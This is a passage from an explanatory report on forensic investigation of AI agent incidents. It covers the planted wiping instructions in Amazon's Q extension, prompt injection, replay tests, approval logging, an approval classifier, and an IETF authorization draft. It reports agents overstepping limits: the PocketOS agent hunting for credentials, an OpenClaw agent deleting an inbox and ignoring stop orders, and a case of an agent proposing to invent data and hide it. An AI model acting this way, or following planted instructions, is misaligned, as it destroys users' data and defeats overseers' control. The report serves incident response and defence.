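AWS found the change while investigating a report from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences about a weakness in its build service that could expose such tokens. In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) says that someone had already exploited the weakness. The bulletin gives no date for the discovery, but the removal of the code suggests that AWS knew by 18 July.

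Customers learned of it five days later from 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, and AWS published its bulletin that evening. Anderson found that the release notes for version 1.85 had listed only "Miscellaneous non-user-facing changes". According to SC Media, the bulletin originally described an "attempted" code modification. In the revised bulletin of 25 July, AWS acknowledged that the malicious code went out with the extension.

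AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from executing. Wiz's *CodeBreach* states that the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry in a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reconciles the two accounts by stating that the planted code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the agent. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

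Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, argued that Amazon could not know that no customer had suffered damage. The Stack reports that he pointed out that the text told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's machine, which Amazon could not see. His objection would be decisive if the company had relied on a lack of complaints, but it relied on the code. An error that prevents the agent from starting is much better evidence that the agent deleted nothing.

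### A genuine user and someone else's instruction

Anderson reports that the planted code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with approval requests turned off. The planted instructions told the agent to use whatever AWS credentials it found on the machine.

Suppose Maria, the engineer in the earlier example, had installed version 1.84.0 and the code had worked. CloudTrail would have recorded deletions made from her laptop under her role. An investigator who knew only the user and the command would conclude that she had deleted the resources or asked an agent to do so. The company might then suspend Maria and leave the extension running on her colleagues' machines.

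Giving the agent its own identity would not have solved this problem. The log would have correctly shown that an agent sent the requests in a session Maria started.

Even the agent log could have been misleading. The planted code was meant to pass the text to the agent as its task, where a user's request normally goes, so the harness might have recorded it as a message from Maria. The disabled approvals would have looked like standing authority from her, although the outsider's code had turned them off. Her credential gave the agent technical permission, but its instruction came from someone with no authority over her systems.

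### Records that show where an instruction came from

To clear Maria, an investigator would have to trace the text back from the agent to the extension, and from the extension to the repository. Several records would help:

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version and hash of the extension | Whether Maria's machine had the affected release | It identifies the file, not the author of each line |
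| Publisher's signature | That the file is the one the publisher released | It also covers code that an outsider added before the release |
| Repository history | When a line was added, and through which account | Someone may have stolen the account's credential |
| Record of running programs | Whether Maria or the extension started the agent, and with which settings | The company may have no such record for her laptop |
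| System prompt in force | The general instructions the agent received from its vendor or the company | The current version may differ from the one used |
| Documents and tool outputs, each with its source | What else the agent had read before it acted | A copied passage may have lost its source |

AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. A company can use it to check whether a saved file is that version, even if someone has renamed it. A valid signature would not have protected users, because Amazon itself built and released the file.

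The repository history also needs checking, because the outsider had reused the description of another contributor's earlier change, which made the malicious change look routine in a list. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that measures such as compulsory signatures on individual changes might have prevented the attack. Such a signature ties a change to its author's key.

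Some of the GitHub entries had disappeared by the time Bargury looked, but he recovered them from GH Archive, a separate public record of GitHub activity. He still couldn't establish how the malicious change got into the main version of the code, or who triggered an automated account that was involved. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting public evidence of the incident. Before removing malicious code, a company should save the entries that show how it got there.

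Indirect prompt injection means steering an agent through the material it reads. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes malicious files that could steer the two tools when a user had them read the files in a chat. Some of the instructions could be hidden with invisible characters, which a screenshot would not show, so investigators need the original file.

Even when every document has been kept, investigators need to be able to tell which one an agent's log refers to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. The agents had cited their inputs by labels such as "in-3". Two language models, acting as investigators, had to identify which cited record contained a particular value, such as an account number.

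In 28 of the 64 cases, a reliable answer required a table linking the labels to the records. Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of the 28 and was right in 22, but only by guessing. With the table, it gave correct and supported answers in 24. A simple program that matched text and labels handled all 64 cases correctly, and without the table it declined to answer only those 28. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the tool calls and results in order, the user's authentic request, the agent's own account, and the links between labels and records. The request has to come from the channel the user typed in, because a document can contain a quoted or faked request.

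### Uninstructed and adversarially instructed actions

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which includes a definition that separates cases like Amazon Q from cases like PocketOS. The guidance is voluntary and is written for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". They say it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

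The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Actions that result from prompt injection, or from a model that someone has deliberately given a hidden harmful behaviour, count as instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. An adversary can instruct an agent without any authority, so an instructed action may still be unauthorised.

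| | Uninstructed action | Action instructed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Example | PocketOS, if Crane's account is right | Amazon Q, if the planted code had worked |
| Where to look for the cause | The task, the agent's permissions, the harness and the model's behaviour | The route by which the instruction arrived, and who controlled it |
| What to stop first | The agent and its access | The same, plus the malicious text or software wherever else it is installed |
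| Lasting repair | Narrower permissions, clearer limits on the task, better monitoring | Protection of releases and of the material agents read |
| Who else may be affected | Users of the same agent with similar access | Everyone who received the same text or software |

After the Amazon Q incident, AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, and told customers to stop using version 1.84.0. Rewriting the agent's general instructions would have left the outsider with a working token. Searching for an intruder would not have helped PocketOS find out why its agent looked for a token outside its task. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in both cases.

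An investigator who treats an attack as an agent's mistake may also stop investigating too early. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirmed another weakness in build settings, which could have let an outsider introduce code into four other public repositories.

The classification depends on the same records of origin. If the harness has discarded a malicious document, an action that an adversary instructed will look as if no one instructed it. Investigators should therefore not settle on a cause until they have accounted for everything the agent read. Honest mistakes are harder to classify. When an Amazon engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki, no adversary was involved. If an agent had acted on the same page, it would be debatable whether the company had instructed the action.

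The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's system without instructions. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses "rogue" for the agents the guidance covers. The word would be misleading for an agent that followed text planted by an outsider.

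### Testing whether a passage caused the action

A stored context can prove that the model received a passage before it acted, but not that the passage caused the action. Maria might have asked for the same deletion herself. *AgentSentry* (2026) notes that in prompt injection the same action may continue the user's task or result from outside content, so examining the content alone is not enough to tell which. The agent's reasoning text may not mention the passage even if it caused the action.

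A replay, like the one that could have tested the Replit agent's explanation, provides better evidence, because investigators can remove the passage and see whether the agent still acts. They first have to find the right place to start. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one in which the agent decided on it. A replay that starts at the deletion command may therefore begin too late. Starting the whole task again has the opposite problem, because the run may diverge for unrelated reasons, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns. A useful test goes like this:

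1. Restore the agent's context and surroundings to their state just before the suspected decision, with simulated tools that can't delete anything real.
2. Run the agent from there many times without changing the context.
3. Remove the passage, or replace it with harmless text of the same length, and run the agent equally often.
4. Compare how often it attempts the deletion.

Suppose the agent attempts the deletion in 90 of 100 runs with the passage and in 5 of 100 without it. If those rates are accurate, at most 5 of the 90 attempts would have happened anyway. The passage then very probably caused the original deletion too, provided the replay reproduces the original conditions. If the agent instead attempted the deletion in 85 of 100 runs without the passage, the passage would explain few of the attempts.

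Shah notes that the outputs of models running on a provider's servers vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, so the result is a probability rather than a repeat of the original run. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes and excluded real tools with side effects.

Restoring the original conditions is difficult because a saved state can omit something that affects the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment and continued from identical copies of each, using a fixed procedure instead of a language model. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include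 the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. When the researchers restored that position, every copy matched the original run.

Investigators should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original record before they remove anything. Replays that agree with each other may still all share the same omission. The comparison should cover the steps as well as the final results, which matched in all 24 states even when the steps differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that an exact replay may be unavailable for models on a provider's servers.

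A replay can also be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues had one case in their simulated bank that was suitable for a removal test, and ran it twice with the suspected source and twice without. The harmful action didn't recur in any of the four runs, so the test couldn't show what had caused it. For Amazon Q there was no agent run to replay, because the planted code failed to start the agent. Investigators could correct the code's error in an isolated environment to see whether the agent would have followed the planted instructions, but the repository history is much better evidence of where those instructions came from.

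Even a successful replay shows only what influenced the agent, not who authorised the action. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 pairs of cases in which a user had authorised the action. In one example, the user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and either the user supplies her account number or the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. The lookup influences the transfer, but the user still chose the recipient. In all 24 pairs, a score based on causal influence made the case look more like an attack when the tool supplied the value, although the action and the authorisation were the same. If a replay shows that a document caused a deletion, investigators still have to find out who wrote the document and whether that person had authority over the data.

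## Human approval: what an approve or reject decision proves

When a harness asks a person to approve an operation and logs the answer, the log entry proves only that someone signed in to a certain account chose "approve" or "reject" for that operation at a certain time. An investigator still has to find out whether the software followed the decision and whether the person understood what they were deciding.

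### Testing whether the decision takes effect

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents and the software around them follow approve and reject decisions. An agent fails if it carries out a rejected operation, even if it later reverses it. It also fails if it doesn't finish approved work within a set number of turns.

The agent passes the second test if no eligible action is still pending when the turns run out. An action is pending if the person's latest decision authorises it and it has not been done. A pending action is eligible if the person still authorises it, it is still possible, and any conditions attached to it still hold. Both tests apply when a person approves one cancellation and rejects another.

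A program can prevent every rejected operation, or complete every approved one, without reading the decision. In the study, a program that never acted prevented all 100 rejected operations but completed none of the 100 approved ones, and a program that always acted did the reverse. Deng and colleagues therefore ran each case twice from the same starting point and changed only the decision. They checked the outcome in the system's own data instead of using a language model to judge it.

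The first experiment used a simulated online shop, where agents cancel orders, exchange items and change addresses. Each of three models handled 100 cases:

| Model | Approved work completed | Rejected operations carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Seven of the 300 approvals therefore left work unfinished. In most of the seven, the model asked again about something the user had already approved. One of these requests was arguably justified, because the model had found a price difference the user might not have known about. In another case, the model confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order.

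The researchers then ran 3,300 more approvals with different wordings of the prompt, and 68 left work unfinished. Restating exactly what the user had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol from 142 to 150 completions out of 150, but Claude Haiku 5.5 still left six of 150 unfinished with the same change. When the prompt included a running list of approved and completed work, all three models completed all 150. The list is promising but unproven, because the differences were not statistically significant when the researchers compared whole tasks.

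### Approved work that the harness lost

Larger failures occurred outside the model. Deng and colleagues tested several frameworks, ready-made components for building a harness, and kept the model's tool calls fixed so that any loss had to come from the framework. They also tested public workflows for n8n, a program for automating processes by connecting steps.

| Software | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
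| CrewAI | Work resumes after a pause for approval | 336 of 672 approved operations never ran, and all 672 rejections held |
| Google ADK | One combined reply approves two cancellations | Only one cancellation ran, in all three tasks with each model |
| Agno | The user withdraws an approved transfer and approves another | The withdrawn transfer ran in all four approved cases |
| Agno | Another payment uses up the reserve on which the approval depended | The transfer ran in all four approved cases |
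| OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph | The researchers replay saved proposals | The frameworks lost no approved work |
| n8n | The user rejects the operation | 4 of 59 workflows carried it out |

CrewAI saved the approval correctly, but when a flow had paused during parallel or branching steps, it did not put the approved step back on its schedule. The researchers repaired a copy of the code to track the waiting steps, and all 672 approved operations then ran. The 672 cases were repetitions of 42 proposals, so the loss of exactly half probably reflects how many test runs reached the faulty code. It is not an estimate of how often CrewAI users lose approved work.

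With Google ADK, both cancellations ran if the user's replies arrived separately. A fault like this could matter during an attack. If an analyst approved the isolation of two laptops in one reply and the harness isolated only one, the log would contain two approvals while the intruder kept working on the second laptop. To establish that both laptops were off the network, an investigator would also need the security console's record.

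The Agno cases show why an investigator also needs the latest decision. The framework ran the old transfer before processing the message that withdrew it. The old approval would be genuine, but the person had changed their mind by the time the money moved.

Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked whether the reviewer had approved or rejected the action. They sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed the correct path for a rejection but wrote the status "Approved", and changing that word to "Pending" repaired it. None of the four deleted anything, but a workflow that wiped devices could contain the same mistake. All four passed a check that an approval step was present, so an auditor should reject a harmless test operation and see whether it runs anyway.

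To locate a fault, Deng and colleagues compare the decision with the calls the model generated, the calls the harness sent, and the effects in the receiving system. If the model never generated an approved call, the fault lies in how the model handled the decision. If the model generated the call but the harness never sent it, the fault lies in the harness. An effect that follows a rejection suggests that the software ignored the rejection.

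The researchers deliberately chose cases likely to cause trouble, and they picked the n8n workflows because they could interpret the approval steps. The results therefore show that these faults exist, but not how common they are in companies.

### What the approver could see

A rejected command that ran anyway is easy to recognise as a fault, but an approval is harder to interpret when the approver could not see the command's consequences. Hua and colleagues, whose system checks agents' logs against written rules, accept an approval only if it came before the operation and matches its session, tool and inputs. For example, permission to send one email to Alice does not cover a changed message or a different recipient.

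An exact match doesn't help much if the inputs are hard to read. Agents often work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands. A command can name its target through a variable, which the shell replaces with a value when the command runs. For example, `rm -rf $WORK/*` deletes the contents of the folder that WORK names. If WORK is empty, the command starts deleting at the top of the disk. An approver would see the same text in both cases.

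Hua and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the value of such a variable wrong and ran a deletion command on the user's home folder. Their system can require approval of an exact shell command, but it cannot determine which files the command will delete or whether the user agreed to delete each one. Scripts pose a similar problem because the command that starts a script may show only its name.

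Before asking for approval, a harness could list the files the command would remove, show the approver the folder and the number of files, and save the list with the decision. The files may still change before the command runs, so an investigator would also want a list of what it removed.

Consent given in ordinary conversation is even harder for software to check. Hua and colleagues' improvement from structured records came entirely from simulated airline and shop conversations. In those, detection of runs with violations rose from 16.3% to 62.6% for one model and from 19.2% to 57.6% for another. The change included a tool that the agent used to ask for permission and store the answer. Unstructured consent can also cause false alarms. When a user asked an agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address, the system flagged the email because the address wasn't on its list of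 permitted recipients.

### Whether the approver considered it

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

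The other 86.4% approved the dangerous command, not far below the 97% approval rate for all prompts in ordinary use. The two figures come from different groups of people, but they suggest that approval is very weak evidence that a command was safe. The testers may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system because they had nothing of their own to lose, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

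Users seem to consider larger decisions more closely. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about the approach rather than safety, but a person who rejects a plan has most likely read at least part of it.

An investigator can look in the harness's log for signs that the approver was paying attention, if it recorded them. An approval one second after a long script appeared is strong evidence that nobody read the script. A three-minute delay is much weaker evidence that somebody did, because the approver may have been away from the screen. The number of earlier prompts in the session is also worth recording, because the testers' performance fell so sharply.

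An operation may also have run without anyone clicking to approve it. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed certain shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The authorisation for an operation in one of those sessions may be a setting that the user chose weeks earlier.

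### A model that decides what the user authorised

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks most of the actions that would otherwise have needed the user's approval. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Edits inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick decision on everything else, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

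The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, not whether it would help with the user's task. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. In one internal incident that Anthropic used as an example, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Auto mode's default rules block such searches.

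Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's own text and the results of its tools. It does this because the agent could argue in its text that the user had implicitly agreed, and a malicious document could reach the classifier through a tool result. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up.

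The earlier of the two accounts reports that Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and that it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history, or assume that an earlier approval covered a similar action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous.

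A classifier's decision is not an approval, because no named person made it. At most, the user gave standing authority for whatever the classifier allowed. If a log labelled both a click and a classifier's decision as "approved", readers couldn't tell them apart, so the harness should record who or what decided, as Hua and colleagues' system does.

The word "user" in a log can also be misleading. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally go. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, while it is still possible to see that an agent chose it. An investigator who has only the second agent's log could mistake the first agent's instruction for a person's request.

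### The inbox of a Meta safety director

A requirement to ask first can also disappear before the agent reaches the operation. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In February 2026 she reported that the agent, OpenClaw running on a Mac mini, had deleted her inbox without waiting for her permission. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and describes her screenshots.

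According to Fortune (2026), Yue had tried this on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which summarises older messages in the agent's context, and Yue thinks her instruction was lost in this step. Compaction could also have removed Lemkin's freeze from the Replit agent's context.

Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she said she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one. The compaction summary would show whether the order to wait was still there, but Yue's posts don't include that summary. How much the agent deleted is also uncertain. Fortune reported that it deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw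 AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says it deleted hundreds of emails.

Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. The agent kept running commands until she reached the computer. Compaction can't fully explain this, because her messages were new. Either the harness did not pass them to the model in time, or the model received them and carried on. A log of when each message entered the model's context would show which happened.

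Hua and colleagues considered whether their system would have caught the deletions. If the harness had stored Yue's consent as structured data and the agent had used a dedicated tool for deleting email, the system could have identified every unapproved deletion. If the agent had worked through a shell, the system could have flagged only an unapproved command, not the emails it removed. The screenshots show that the agent did use shell commands. One command included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Even if the agent had asked Yue to approve that command, she could not have seen from it which emails she would lose.

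As with Lemkin's freeze, an enforced rule would not have depended on the agent's context, because the harness could have blocked any deletion until it received an approval. The harness should also save each summary along with the messages it replaced, since a model usually writes these summaries and may do so badly or dishonestly. Hua and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI observed during training, in which an agent wrote a task summary proposing to invent missing data and hide this from the user.

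### A second approver for mass operations

One person's approval offers little protection if an intruder controls that person's account. On 11 March 2026 an attacker wiped laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers at Stryker, a US medical technology company. Stryker (2026) told customers that the attacker had used Microsoft Intune, a legitimate service that companies use to manage employees' devices. The attack wiped tens of thousands of devices (Fixed Intel, *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*, based on reporting by BleepingComputer). People carried out this attack, but an agent with the same access to Intune could send the same commands.

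A week later, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive operations such as wiping devices. Intune offers this as an option called Multi Admin Approval, described in Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*. An administrator submits a request with a written justification, and a different administrator from a designated group approves or rejects it. After approval, the first administrator must confirm the operation before Intune carries it out. Even a global administrator, who has the broadest rights in Microsoft's cloud directory, cannot approve their own request.

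Whether this would have protected Stryker depends on what access the attacker had, which Stryker did not specify in its letter or its March updates:

- With a single administrator's account, the attacker could have requested the wipes but not approved them.
- With a second account from the approver group, the attacker could have done both. Someone able to create accounts and add them to that group might have supplied the second approver themselves.
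- With an application's credential, the attacker could have avoided the second approval altogether. According to Recast Software, Intune did not apply the requirement to applications until June 2026.

The second approval would also have left better evidence, because Intune's audit log records both the requests and the approval process. Investigators would have had the requesting account, the justification and the approver's decision. If the attacker had used two accounts, the log would have identified both. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) gives a reason to keep records outside the company's own machines. The company first reported no malware, but on 23 March it said the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity.

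A blocked attack could still go unnoticed for a while, because Intune does not notify approvers of new requests. An attacker's requests might sit in the list until an administrator checks it, and they expire after three days without action. Intune shows each change of status for up to 30 days, so investigators should export the audit log early.

The June change is particularly relevant to agents, because an agent often works through an application's credential. According to Microsoft, a protected operation now goes like this:

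1. The application sends its request with a justification.
2. Intune refuses to carry it out and returns an approval code.
3. A human administrator reviews the request in Intune's admin centre. Applications cannot approve or reject anything.
4. After an approval, the application sends the original request again with the code.

The code lets an investigator connect the operation with the approval. But the agent and the approver are separate only if the agent has its own credential. If an agent works in an administrator's signed-in browser, Intune will probably treat its clicks as the administrator's. A company can also exempt an application from needing a second approval. A second administrator has to approve the exemption, and Intune logs it, so an investigator should check for an exemption before assuming that an application's wipe had a second approval.

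Two-person approval delays operations meant to stop an attack. Microsoft (2026) recommends introducing it first for device wipes and changes to administrators' roles, deciding in advance who can approve during an incident, and documenting an emergency route with a review afterwards. Endpoint isolation is poorly suited to a second approval because it is urgent and easy to undo. A mass wipe is rarely urgent and may destroy files that exist nowhere else, so a second approval makes much more sense there.

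### How often to ask

The best argument for asking a person to approve every operation is that rejecting one usually stops it. None of the 300 rejected operations in Deng and colleagues' shop experiment went ahead, and 55 of the 59 n8n workflows also complied with rejections. The models complied with another 72 rejections when the researchers added pressure, such as an urgent delivery or an earlier, broader approval. A careful person can also judge consent better than a classifier that misses 17% of unauthorised actions. Anthropic acknowledges this, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

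The argument against asking for approval every time is that few people stay careful. The testers' performance fell, and there is evidence that frequent prompts also lead users to turn the protection off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

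Adding human review to a classifier gives little extra protection if the person is no longer reading the commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%) and missed 110.

Companies would do better to save human approval for the few operations that are hard to undo or affect many people at once, and to show the approver the full list of targets. Approvals are also better evidence when they are rare, because the approver is more likely to have read the request and to remember it.

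## The IETF draft: tying each operation to a recorded grant

When a person approves an operation in a harness, the system that carries it out usually receives only a credential and a few parameters. A draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) would move the decision to an authorisation server, a separate service that issues permissions. The server records each permission as a grant, with its holder, scope and period of validity, and the agent sends proof of the grant with its request. An investigator can then trace the operation to the grant, and the grant to the person or policy behind it.

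*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing standards instead of inventing new ones. The most important is OAuth, which Railway also uses to let an outside application act for a user. The draft's writers work for six companies, including AWS, OpenAI and the identity provider Okta.

The IETF's working group on software identity, WIMSE, has adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues, now named draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that it has approved it. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless someone updates it, and no company has to follow it.

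The IETF's minutes of the group's July 2026 meeting record several statements of support for the draft. One participant objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted its premise that every agent is a "workload", roughly a running program with its own identity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes the version the group adopted, and the quoted passages on approvals and audit logs match the July text.

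### An operation from start to finish

Suppose a security agent with the identifier "secops-agent" wants to disable account 4711. Under the draft, the operation goes like this:

1. When the agent starts, a provisioning service checks its software and surroundings and issues a short-lived credential. The credential ties the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key, so that the agent can prove who is calling. The language model itself must not have access to the credential.
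2. The agent asks the authorisation server for permission to disable accounts in the company's directory.
3. An analyst signs in to the server and approves the request, or the server applies a policy that already allows it.
4. The server records the grant and issues an access token that represents it.
5. The agent sends "disable account 4711" to the directory with the token. The directory checks that the token is genuine, still valid and meant for the directory, and that it covers the operation. The directory can also apply rules of its own.
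6. The server logs its decision, the directory logs the operation and the harness logs the tool call, all with the same correlation identifier.

Kasselman and colleagues advise against permanent keys, which are hard to replace, don't identify the caller and work for anyone who finds them. The Railway token at PocketOS was such a key. A short-lived token left in a forgotten file would probably have expired before an agent found it.

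### Whose authority the token carries

An access token can identify both the agent and the person it acts for. The invented examples below show the main fields of two tokens, using OAuth's names for them:

| Field | Acting for an analyst | Acting on the agent's own authority |
|---|---|---|
| "client_id", the agent | secops-agent | secops-agent |
| "sub", the party whose authority it uses | analyst-17 | secops-agent |
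| "aud", the system that should accept it | Company directory | Company directory |
| "scope", what it permits | Disable accounts | Disable accounts |
| "exp", when it expires | 02:20 | 02:20 |

To act for the analyst, the agent sends her to the authorisation server, usually in a web browser. She signs in and approves the access. The server then gives the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for a token after proving its own identity. The agent never handles the analyst's password, and the directory's log can include both her identifier and the agent's. If the agent used her signed-in session instead, as coding agents often do with an engineer's cloud role, the log might contain only her identifier.

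An agent acting on its own authority proves its identity to the server and receives a token without anyone signing in. The token doesn't identify a person, so an investigator has to find the policy that allowed the grant and whoever was responsible for that policy. This arrangement suits a security agent that contains incidents at night under standing authority.

Even a token with the analyst's identifier proves only that the agent could use her authority to disable accounts. She may not have asked the agent to disable account 4711. The agent might have chosen the account itself, or followed an instruction in a malicious email.

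When one agent delegates work to another, the record can also fail to show which of them acted. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from that first agent. OAuth has a way to list each party in such a chain, but it only helps if each agent has its own identity.

### The minimum audit record

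Kasselman and colleagues require every audit log to cover at least seven items. For account 4711, they might look like this:

| Required item | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent's authenticated identifier | secops-agent |
| The user or system it acted for, if any | analyst-17 |
| The resource or tool | Company directory |
| The action requested and the decision | Disable account, allowed |
| The time and a correlation identifier | 02:14:07, req-88c1 |
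| Any security assessment that influenced the decision | The agent's software passed its check |
| Any revocation or other remedy, and its cause | Token revoked at 02:17 after unusual requests |

The log must also be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected. An investigator could learn more from these entries than from "account disabled by svc-secops at 02:14", because they record the agent, the analyst and the decision. The investigator could also use the correlation identifier to find the matching entries elsewhere.

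The minimum omits two useful items, an identifier for the grant and the version of the policy, although Kasselman and colleagues mention logging an identifier or hash of the token instead of the token itself. The policy version matters most when an agent acts on its own authority. The draft expects policies to have versions but leaves their format and content to each company.

### Confirmations in a chat window

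Many harnesses ask the user to confirm a tool call in the conversation window. Under the draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to turn the confirmation into a grant from the authorisation server before it acts.

One way to do this is with an existing protocol for approvals on a separate device. The agent requests permission from the server, the server sends a notification to the analyst's phone, and she approves or rejects the request there. The server writes the record, so a faulty or compromised harness cannot fabricate her approval. If a workflow continued after she rejected the request, as some did in tests of approval software, the directory would refuse the call because there was no grant. This protection fails if the agent already holds a token that covers the operation.

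Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this protocol fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task, and that further design work may be needed. The grant is better evidence of who approved than of how carefully they considered it, since the analyst may approve on her phone without reading the request.

### The missing account number

Zhao, a researcher at the University of Southern California, points out that the draft's minimum record includes the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. In the example above, the record would read "Disable account, allowed" whether the agent disabled account 4711, a contractor's account or the emergency administrator account. The grant has a similar weakness if its scope is only "disable accounts". An analyst might approve it to block a contractor whose password had leaked, and the agent could then lock out the head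 of payroll under the same grant.

One mechanism in the draft could narrow the gap. A receiving system can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is tied to the details of one transaction and doesn't work if those details change. The directory could use one to tie its internal steps to account 4711. But the exchange happens after the agent has presented its access token, so the transaction token would establish what the agent requested but not what the analyst approved.

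A draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026) covers the access check itself. A tool declares how its parameters map to the company's access rules, and a gateway passes the actual values to the service that decides whether to allow the call. That service could refuse a call on account 4711 while allowing calls on other accounts. Because the service would still be applying a policy, its decision would not be evidence that a person had approved the operation on that account.

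The simplest remedy is to put the arguments in the grant. The analyst would approve "disable account 4711", and the directory would reject the token for any other account. She wouldn't have to approve each account separately, because one grant could list ten. Zhao proposes adding the arguments to the minimum audit record as well. The working group is aware of the problem. The IETF's mailing-list index shows 14 messages about tying authorised calls to specific tool-call arguments between 1 and 3 September 2026.

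### Five conditions for an audit

The missing account number is one example of a log that contains plenty of entries but can't answer the question. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions, which they call dimensions, for deciding afterwards whether an agent's action complied with a rule and who was responsible:

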